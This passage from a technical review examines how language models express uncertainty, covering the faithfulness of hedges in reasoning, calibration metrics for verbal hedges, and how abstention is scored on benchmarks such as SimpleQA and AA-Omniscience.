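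Some of the drop in decisiveness may come from the scoring. Earlier faithfulness studies split a reply into assertions and scored each one, whereas this study scores each step as a whole. The judge's guidance includes an example made up of two questions, beginning "Are you open to changing your view?", with a decisiveness score of 0.011. Reasoning traces contain many questions, which assert nothing. A run with more questions would score as less decisive even if the model worded every claim as firmly as before.

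Other evidence suggests that much of the hesitation is stylistic. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared how often sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" before and after a model had settled on its answer. In three models, these openings were about as common after as before, so "wait" is not a reliable sign that the answer is still open.

Learning from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always make hedging less faithful. Gani and colleagues also compared two reasoning models built on the same Qwen3 base. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a cMFG* of 0.79 on HLE under DeepConf, while Qwen3-8B, with its developer's own reasoning training, had 0.55. The first model was more decisive and had lower DeepConf confidence, so its decisiveness and confidence were closer together.

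Gani and colleagues tried the metacognitive prompt that had raised cMFG in ordinary models, together with a request to express confidence within the working. Averaged over the five sets, neither main model's cMFG* moved by more than 0.01 under any estimator, though the 8B model's accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. Average decisiveness moved by less than 0.03 in both models, so the prompt barely changed how decisive the working sounded. The metacognitive part asks for hedges in the model's answers, and the scores would not have reflected any improvement there.

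### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Two studies from 2025 reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. At the end of its reasoning, each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an expected calibration error of 0.04, against 0.13 for the ordinary version. The two had almost the same accuracy (73% and 72%), so better answers can't explain the difference.

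Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much reasoning a single model could write before it gave an answer and a confidence percentage. With no reasoning, the percentage separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80.

The 2025 studies conflict with Gani and colleagues mostly because they measure different things. The 2025 studies compare a model's final statement of confidence with whether its answer is right, while Gani and colleagues compare the wording of every step with estimates of the model's internal confidence. A model could hedge out of habit throughout its reasoning and still finish with a well-chosen percentage.

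Both patterns appear on the same datasets, since Zeng and colleagues used AIME and SuperGPQA, where Gani and colleagues found less faithful wording after reasoning training. On AIME, training Qwen2.5 32B on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning cut its calibration error from 0.75 to 0.24 and raised its accuracy from 10% to 66%. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 85% to 90%, so much of the improvement in calibration came from solving more problems. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.62 to 0.70.

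Studies of final confidence also disagree with one another. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and became more overconfident the longer they reasoned. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' main result, which compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve either.

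Hedges in a model's reasoning seem to affect the confidence it finally states. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from one model's reasoning, then let the model state its confidence again. On trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.11 because the model became overconfident, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved from 0.78 to 0.84. Removing the detours and alternative answers did more damage, raising the error to 0.16 and lowering the AUROC to 0.73.

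Hedges in the working can also help predict errors. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) counted hedges in the working of seven models, or in summaries of it. Answers with no hedges in the working were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. The ratio of hedges to checking phrases such as "let me verify" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75. The length of the working alone reached 0.70, so hedges may partly predict errors only because harder questions take more working, which leaves more room for hedges. Hedges can still be useful warnings of difficulty even if they don't match the model's confidence at each step.

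A direct test would run the model many times on the same question and compare the hedge in its final answer with how often the other runs reach that answer. The objection to plain resampling applies to individual steps, but final answers can be compared however much the reasoning behind them differs. Each run takes a lot of compute, though. Testing models this way before and after reasoning training would show whether the training makes hedging more faithful in the answers users read.

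### Whether "intrinsic confidence" is one thing

Podolak and Verma contrast two accounts of where a model's stated confidence comes from. In the first, the model reads its confidence off an internal state. In the second, it has to write out alternatives before it can judge how sure it is. They favour the second, partly because another model, GPT-4o-mini, could predict errors from the working alone almost as well as the first model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85.

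But the two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked the answers differently. The poor result without any working shows that the model couldn't report its confidence in that format, not that it had none to report. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, were able to train a model to estimate from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

An earlier paper, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), compared models' confidence scores for their own answers with their willingness to keep those answers when asked to reconsider. The two agreed only loosely, and the paper concludes that models of that time had no internally coherent sense of confidence. Gani and colleagues suggest more cautiously that a model may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the method used to estimate it.

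The three estimators would disagree even in a perfectly coherent model, because they measure different things. A model can assign very high probability to the answer 12 and still have many ways to phrase its next sentence, which lowers its word probabilities. After adopting a false assumption, a model may assign high probability to its next step and still reach another answer if it starts again. Sampling noise and RCC's delay weaken the correlations further.

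"Intrinsic confidence" therefore covers at least three quantities: how predictable the next word is, how repeatable the next step is given everything written so far, and how repeatable the final answer is when the model starts over. Anyone claiming that hedging is faithful needs to specify which quantity they mean. Users who read "probably" in an answer likely care most about the third, which none of Gani and colleagues' estimators measures.

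## Scoring hedges against whether the answer is right

Every measure of intrinsic confidence describes the model, but someone who reads "Harold Pinter probably wrote it" usually wants to know who wrote the screenplay. For this reader, a hedge should match the chance that the answer is correct.

A single answer is either correct or incorrect, so it can't show whether "probably" was the right word. A tester has to turn the hedges in many answers into numbers, then use an answer key to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, as with stated percentages.

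### A worked example

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups a Qwen model's answers from its own knowledge by their wording and reports how often the answers in each group were right. The assigned probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Wording | Answers | Assigned probability | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 1.00 | 58.7% |
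| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 0.95 | 79.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 0.70 | 41.7% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 0.40 | 28.3% |

With these values, the ECE is 0.33, and the plain statements account for 84% of it. "I believe" and "likely" are 28 points too strong, but they appear in too few answers to add much to the ECE.

The AUROC depends on where the tester ranks the plain statements. If the tester ranks them as the most certain wording, the AUROC is 0.47, slightly worse than chance. If the tester ranks them between "I am confident" and "I believe", which matches their accuracy, it is 0.62. The three levels of wording are in the right order, but a reader would have to know that this model's plain statements are less reliable than its "I am confident" statements.

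Besides human ratings and judge models, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists another source for the assigned probabilities, a mapping learned from example answers. The numbers that Duan and colleagues fitted to each model's hedges are of this kind. For each hedge, they chose the number c that minimizes the average of this loss, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

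loss = −z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

If every answer has one hedge, the best c for "probably" is the share of answers containing "probably" that are right. Duan and colleagues also pull the values of similar phrases together, because rare phrases appear in too few answers to give reliable values on their own. Numbers fitted this way have almost no calibration error on the answers used to fit them, even if the model writes "almost certain" before answers that are right 30% of the time. They can be used to test discrimination, but only numbers from people can show whether the wording would mislead a person.

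### Hedges that nobody asked for

Many studies tell the model to hedge, but *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined hedges that five open models produced without being asked. The models answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with the key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

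The models declined or asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. Across the complete and incomplete versions, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong, so a hedge did indicate a higher risk of error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses on incomplete questions, hardly more than the 22.3% of wrong answers they hedged on complete questions.

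The 75.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as a plain statement. They also found the categories hard to apply. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 1 only after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

### A small model trained on human ratings

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate whole sentences instead of a fixed list of phrases. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote answers to 200 SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, with five workers per sentence.

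For each intended level of confidence, the researchers averaged the ratings from workers who had reliably followed the instructions, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings became the test set. The filtering removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed genuine disagreement about how confident a sentence sounds.

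Tao and colleagues trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the ratings. On the test set its typical error was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points with the decisiveness prompt from the 2024 faithfulness study and by about 14 when simply asked for a score. The comparison is tilted towards the small model because it was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings. The decisiveness prompt also gives refusals the maximum score, whereas the workers were told to give them zero. The small model is clearly faster and cheaper. It scored a run of SimpleQA in about a second for almost nothing, while GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt took more than ten minutes and cost about $3.

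### What asking for hedges changes

Tao and colleagues used the small model to score hedging under two prompts. The first asked only for a short, full answer, and the second also told the model to hedge "precisely" if it was uncertain. The table shows the change from the first prompt to the second.

| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
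| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | NQ-Open | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | NQ-Open | 0.30 → 0.21 | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B | PopQA | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
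| gpt-oss-120b | NQ-Open | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.63 → 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | PopQA | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.68 → 0.72 |

With the plain prompt, most models' wording was a poor guide to which answers were right. The extra sentence improved both scores for all ten models tested on SimpleQA, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC went from poor to the best in the table, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

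GPT-5 hedged poorly even though it had information about whether its answers were right. When it gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 instead of hedging, its AUROC was 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.49 for scores and 0.82 for verbal hedges. GPT-5's hedging improved a lot when it could use about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, so its poor result may apply mainly to quick answers.

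In tests by Tao and colleagues, requested hedges were a weaker signal than semantic uncertainty, a measure based on whether repeated answers have the same meaning. Semantic uncertainty had the higher AUROC in seven of nine comparisons on the three models tested with all three question sets. Hedges need only one answer, however, and Tao and colleagues describe the two measures as comparable.

Some of the AUROC values may reflect refusals more than hedges. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the ECE but gave them a confidence of zero in the AUROC. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the others without hedging, getting 30 right and 30 wrong. If refusals count as not correct, its AUROC is 0.79, even though its wording is no more confident for right answers than for wrong ones. This may be why GPT-5 mini reached 0.76 on SimpleQA before anyone asked it to hedge.

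They also trained Qwen3 8B to hedge without being asked, with the strength of each hedge based on how much the model's repeated answers agreed. On NQ-Open, its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, its AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 the untrained model reached with the extra sentence in its prompt.

### Calibrating the reader's forecast

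Scoring single sentences works for short answers, but a reader of a long text combines many claims. Band and colleagues had already addressed this in 2024 with their definition based on readers' forecasts. They had a model write a paragraph on a topic, gave a reader the paragraph and a related question, and recorded the probabilities the reader assigned to possible answers. The reader had to ignore prior knowledge. They call the ECE of these forecasts reader ECE.

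They also trained Llama 2 7B for this goal. The model first learned from summaries of several paragraphs it had written for the same prompt. If a claim appeared in 90% of the paragraphs, for example, the summary gave it a confidence of about 90%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

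The trained model had much lower reader ECE than a version trained only to be factual, and its accuracy was similar or better. The improvement held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions. The trained model's confidence levels also varied widely, so the low ECE did not come from stating the same confidence every time.

### Faithfulness Divergence

The average of readers' forecasts can hide disagreement between them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a hedged answer by the spread of probabilities that readers might give it. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β), and its concentration, α + β, is larger when readers agree more closely.

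Their measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), is based on how much readers would have to change their beliefs on learning whether the answer was right. It treats α and β as counts of right and wrong answers seen so far. A right answer adds 1 to α, and a wrong answer adds 1 to β. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Yeh and colleagues multiply it by the concentration, so that overturning a widely shared belief counts for more:

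FD = (α + β) × KL(updated beliefs ‖ original beliefs)

Suppose the answer is wrong. Updating multiplies the original curve at each probability p by (1 − p)(α + β)/β. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the updated beliefs. For whole-number α and β this gives:

FD(wrong) = (α + β) × [log((α + β)/β) − (1/(β + 1) + … + 1/(α + β))]

Swapping α and β gives the formula for a right answer.

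Suppose readers' beliefs about "I think Harold Pinter wrote it" follow a Beta distribution with α = 8 and β = 2, so the mean is 0.8. Pinter is the wrong answer, so FD, where lower is better, is 10 × (1.609 − 1.429) = 1.80. The same hedge on the correct answer, Alex van Warmerdam, would score 10 × (0.223 − 0.211) = 0.12. If readers agreed less, with α = 4 and β = 1, the wrong answer would score 1.63.

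Yeh and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but they score it by whether the answer is right. If a model names Pinter in every repetition, Yona and colleagues' measure favours an unhedged answer, but FD would penalize it more than one with "I think".

FD also creates odd incentives. If all readers interpret the wording the same way and an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the wording with the lowest expected FD conveys about 67%, not 80%. Wording that left some readers fully convinced and the rest fully disbelieving would score close to zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that FD isn't a proper scoring rule and advise against using it as a training objective.

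Their rewriting method, RALC, does not train on FD. It estimates a confidence distribution for an answer and corrects the mean using examples with known solutions. It then finds the five hedges with the closest distributions and has another model use them to rewrite the answer. When the starting estimate came from agreement among repeated answers, RALC reduced FD by 22% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 66% on both SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Calibration error fell by 50%, 59% and 45% respectively.

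The readers in these tests were three small language models, although their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Tao and colleagues' human ratings. A correction learned on TruthfulQA reduced FD on MMLU by 60%, compared with 22% for a correction learned on MMLU itself. This suggests that much of the benefit came from weakening overconfident wording in general, which doesn't require knowing which answers to doubt.

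### Putting a known probability into words

A model could hedge badly because it misjudges its chance of being right or because it chooses the wrong words for a probability it has judged well. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words. They gave nine models numbers representing another system's risk estimates, such as the risk of a flood or of a patient having cancer. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The study covered 100 combinations of likelihood and certainty in six settings, with ten repetitions at each of ten levels of randomness.

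The calibration score compares cases that received different phrases and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the higher number. It then lowers the result if the model left some phrases unused. Because it checks only whether the phrases and numbers are in the same order, it measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration as ECE measures it.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, Qwen3 32B scored 0.78, and the other seven models scored between 0.18 and 0.70. GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrase every time it saw the same case. Its phrases differed from experts' numerical values by only 8 points on average, so it got the level right as well as the order. Giving the models the exact likelihood and certainty values did not raise their scores, which suggests that they had trouble choosing words rather than reading the data.

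For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. These scores are low partly because models lost marks for never calling a prediction "completely uncertain". They had little reason to use that phrase, since even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. Scoring by the actual spread of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

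### Truth or the model's own confidence

The best argument for scoring hedges against the truth is that people bear the consequences of being wrong. Suppose treating a disease causes a patient 1 unit of harm, and leaving it untreated causes 4 if the patient has it. A doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 25%. If a model's wording conveys 10% in cases where 40% of patients have the disease, the doctor will withhold treatment and expect an average harm of 0.4. The actual average will be 1.6, while treating everyone would have caused 1. This can happen even if the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence perfectly. Band and colleagues build on a proof that calibrated forecasts let people estimate such losses correctly.

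The argument for scoring hedges against the model's own confidence is that wording can only convey information the model has. GPT-5 mini was right on about 20% of SimpleQA questions and nearly 60% of NQ-Open questions. If the model had no internal sign of that difference, it would hedge both sets alike, and no single way of converting its hedges into probabilities would be calibrated on both. A truth-based score would then count the model's lack of knowledge as a fault in its wording. Such a score also requires an answer key, which is unavailable when people most need to know whether to trust an answer.

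A model that is often wrong can still score well against the truth if its hedges match how often it is right. Band and colleagues' Llama 2 7B had a reader ECE similar to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge. The two goals can also support each other. When Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only on its own consistency, its factual calibration improved.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two targets. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to hedge exactly the 36 turns on which an AI system was wrong. In another, they hedged according to the system's own uncertainty, which put hedges on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Users distinguished right from wrong turns better with the answer-key hedges, but did about as well with the system's own hedges as with none. No real system has the answer key, so the first condition shows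 the most that hedging could achieve.

A truth-based score can also look good because two errors cancel out. Suppose a model repeats its answers 95% of the time but is right only 70% of the time, and it says "probably", which readers take to mean 70%. Its hedges match its accuracy, but they understate its confidence by 25 points, and its confidence is 25 points too high. If further training raised its accuracy to 95% without changing its wording, "probably" would understate its accuracy by 25 points. A tester who had measured both gaps would already know that the wording did not match the model's confidence.

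## Does "I don't know" fall on the questions the model would get wrong?

A tester can check a hedged answer against the facts, but an abstention contains no answer to check, so the tester has to find out what the model would have said. For example, "I don't know who wrote *The Dress*" is useful if the model would otherwise have named Harold Pinter, but it withholds a correct answer if the model would have named Alex van Warmerdam.

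Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model declines it and whether the model would get it wrong if it had to answer. In this invented example, a model declines 30 of 100 questions and would get 40 wrong if it had to answer them all.

| | Would be wrong | Would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Answered | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

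The precision of abstention is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, here 24/30 or 0.80. Recall is the share of would-be errors that the model avoided by declining, here 24/40 or 0.60. Both are needed, because a model can get perfect precision by declining only one question it would have got wrong, or perfect recall by declining everything.

The phi correlation uses all four cells. If the cells are A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, then:

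phi = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D))

Phi is 0 when declining is unrelated to whether the model would be wrong, and 1 when the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. In the example it is 1,200/2,245, or 0.53. Attempted accuracy, the share of answered questions the model got right, is 54/70, or 77%.

If the same model declined 30 questions at random, it would have gotten about 12 of them wrong and 18 right. Precision would fall to 0.40, the model's overall error rate. Phi would be 0, and attempted accuracy would be 60%, the same as if the model had answered every question.

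Phi also depends on how often the model declines. If the model declines 30 questions and would get 40 wrong, phi can't exceed 0.80, even if all 30 are among those 40. A low phi can therefore mean that the model declines the wrong questions, too few questions, or too many.

### Getting the missing answers

An ordinary test shows how many questions the model declined, but not how many of those it would have got wrong. A tester can find out by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 models in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Their first prompt let a model return "UNANSWERED". Their second prompt, used only for the declined questions, told the model always to give an answer and included ten worked examples in which every question was answered.

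Forcing an answer can distort the table if the model still refuses in the second pass. Pan and colleagues count these refusals as wrong answers, which makes the model's abstentions look better placed than they were. Suppose the model in the example refuses again on three of the six questions it could have answered correctly. Its precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and its phi from 0.53 to 0.62, only because it ignored the instruction to answer. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely do this, but a tester should still publish the number of second-pass refusals.

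The forced answer is also a single random draw. A model that would name van Warmerdam in half of its answers might name Pinter this time, and the tester would record the abstention as well placed. Forcing several answers to each declined question and recording the share that are wrong would reduce this noise. Lucky guesses can also make justified abstentions look misplaced. On yes-or-no questions, a model that knows nothing will be right half the time, so its abstentions would have a precision of only 0.50 even if all of them were justified. Questions that ask for names or dates largely avoid this problem.

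Changing the prompt to require an answer could also change the answers themselves. The model might work through the question more carefully, or it might guess carelessly. A tester can check for this by using the same prompt on questions the model had already answered. If accuracy on those questions changes, the new prompt is affecting more than the decision to decline.

### Separating caution from judgment

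Pan and colleagues wanted a measure that wouldn't change when a model simply became more cautious. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They can't observe either probability from one reply, so they estimate the correlation from the four cells. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to decline and one for how likely it is to err, and that the scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when one score passes a cut-off and errs when the other does. They find the ρ that best reproduces the four counts, then convert it to a rank correlation:

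Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For the 100-question example, ρ is about 0.77 and the Refusal Index about 0.75, compared with a phi of 0.53. The index is higher mainly because it estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, while phi uses only the yes-or-no outcomes, which carry less information. Even if the model had declined 40 questions, the same number it would have got wrong, the same ρ would give a phi of only about 0.55.

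The bell-shaped distribution is an assumption, and the paper's main check on it is weak. Pan and colleagues compared its fit with that of three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. But once the row and column totals of a four-cell table are known, only one number can still vary, and ρ can be set to match it exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumption is right.

Their stability test is better evidence. They gave each model four first-pass prompts, ranging from mildly to very cautious, with questions from SimpleQA. For the five models they report in detail, the Refusal Index varied across the prompts by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions and 39% for the share of questions the models declined. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a Refusal Index that varied by 23%. Across models, the index also had a correlation of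 0.85 with a method that takes much more computation, in which the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the share of refusals to predict errors.

For most of these models, a more cautious prompt led to more abstentions, but they weren't much better targeted at questions the model would get wrong. Attempted accuracy still rose, because declining more questions removes more errors even when the model is no better at choosing which to decline. Pan and colleagues also found that accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the Refusal Index between models. The developer mattered more, with Claude models scoring highest and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scoring lower than their accuracy would predict.

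### What SimpleQA counts

The best-known benchmarks in this area don't force answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions with one short, indisputable answer each. The authors kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, the scores are:

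overall correct = c / (c + i + n)

correct given attempted = c / (c + i)

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

"Correct given attempted" is attempted accuracy, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of that and "overall correct". The model in the example gets 54% overall correct, 77% correct given attempted and an F-score of 0.64.

None of these scores shows whether the model declined the right questions. The same 54 right answers, 16 wrong answers and 30 abstentions could come from very different models:

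| Would-be errors among the 30 declined | Precision | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

The model in the third row knows more than the model in the second, but declines almost at random. SimpleQA gives them identical scores.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and prove in an appendix, that answering always raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The incentive is stronger than that, because answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator either way and 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

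Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative to the F-score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, and switching to it can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% against 35.0%, but with a penalty of one point per error Claude would rank higher, at −7.2 against −22.6.

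Hedges don't affect the grade. The grader marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model adds "I think" or "it is possible that", and a right answer as correct even if the model says it isn't sure.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA, which had some wrong reference answers. It also has an improved grading prompt, and models answer without search or other tools. These changes make the counts more trustworthy, but they still don't show how a model would have answered the questions it declined.

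### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used a penalty in their main score. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt asks for just the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and declined (a). The three measures are:

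Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The example model has an index of 38 and a hallucination rate of 16/46, or 35%. It would get the same scores in every row of the table above because the formulas use only observed counts.

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it isn't the share of answers that are wrong. A model that never declines and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, even if it gets only one question in a thousand wrong. If there are no partial answers, 1 minus the rate is the recall the model would have if all the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. This is 0.65 for the example model, close to its true recall of 0.60, but 0.52 for the model that declined 30 questions at random, whose true recall is 0.30. A model can lower its hallucination rate by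 declining more questions, even ones it would have answered correctly.

A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns more. If the example model learned the answer to one of the questions it used to decline, it would get 55 right, get 16 wrong and decline 29. Its hallucination rate would rise from 34.8% to 35.6%.

On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the lowest hallucination rate belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to only 1%. A model that declined almost everything would have the same rate, so the rate doesn't show that MiniCPM5-1B could tell which questions it would get wrong.

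The index has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model declining every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 they tested. Only three models scored above zero in November 2025, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

Knowing roughly how much a model knows can partly make up for the missing column. GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% wrong. Among answers graded right or wrong, GPT-5 got 44% right and Haiku 42%. If Haiku had declined at random, it would also have got about 42% of the declined questions right, which would mean it knew about as much as GPT-5. That is unlikely because Haiku is a smaller model, so it probably declined mostly questions it would have got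 wrong.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions, after removing questions that had become too easy. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

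The published figures are enough to work out approximate counts for two of the leaders:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Accuracy when answering | 93% | 76% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's abstentions are almost certainly much better than random. If it had declined at random, it would be able to answer 93% of all the questions correctly, but no model on the leaderboard got more than 68% right. If Carbon would have got no more than 68% right when forced to answer every question, its phi would be about 0.7 or higher, counting partial answers as abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 declined so few questions that its phi could not exceed 0.49, even if all its answers to them would have been wrong. These figures are limits rather than measurements, but they suggest that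 Carbon's abstentions match the questions it would get wrong more closely than Fable's do.

A model's index score can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. It answered more questions correctly but also answered more often when uncertain.

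The two effects balanced in Fable 5.1. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. The shares of right and wrong answers therefore both rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the index stayed level.

*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. Declining more questions at random, with no gain in knowledge, would have lowered accuracy, so Astra must have learned more, chosen better which questions to decline, or both. Making both models answer every question would show how much each change contributed.

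Artificial Analysis also includes these measures in its general ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the overall score and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Under this weighting, the score of a model like Fable 5.1 would barely change if it knew slightly more. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, the higher accuracy would add 0.10 points. But its hallucination rate would rise by about 2 points, because the formula would include fewer abstentions, and this would subtract about 0.11 points.

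### Making "I don't know" pay

A scoring rule can encourage good judgment in a model even if it measures that judgment poorly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages of training lead models to guess, and that changing how ordinary benchmarks are scored would help reduce guessing.

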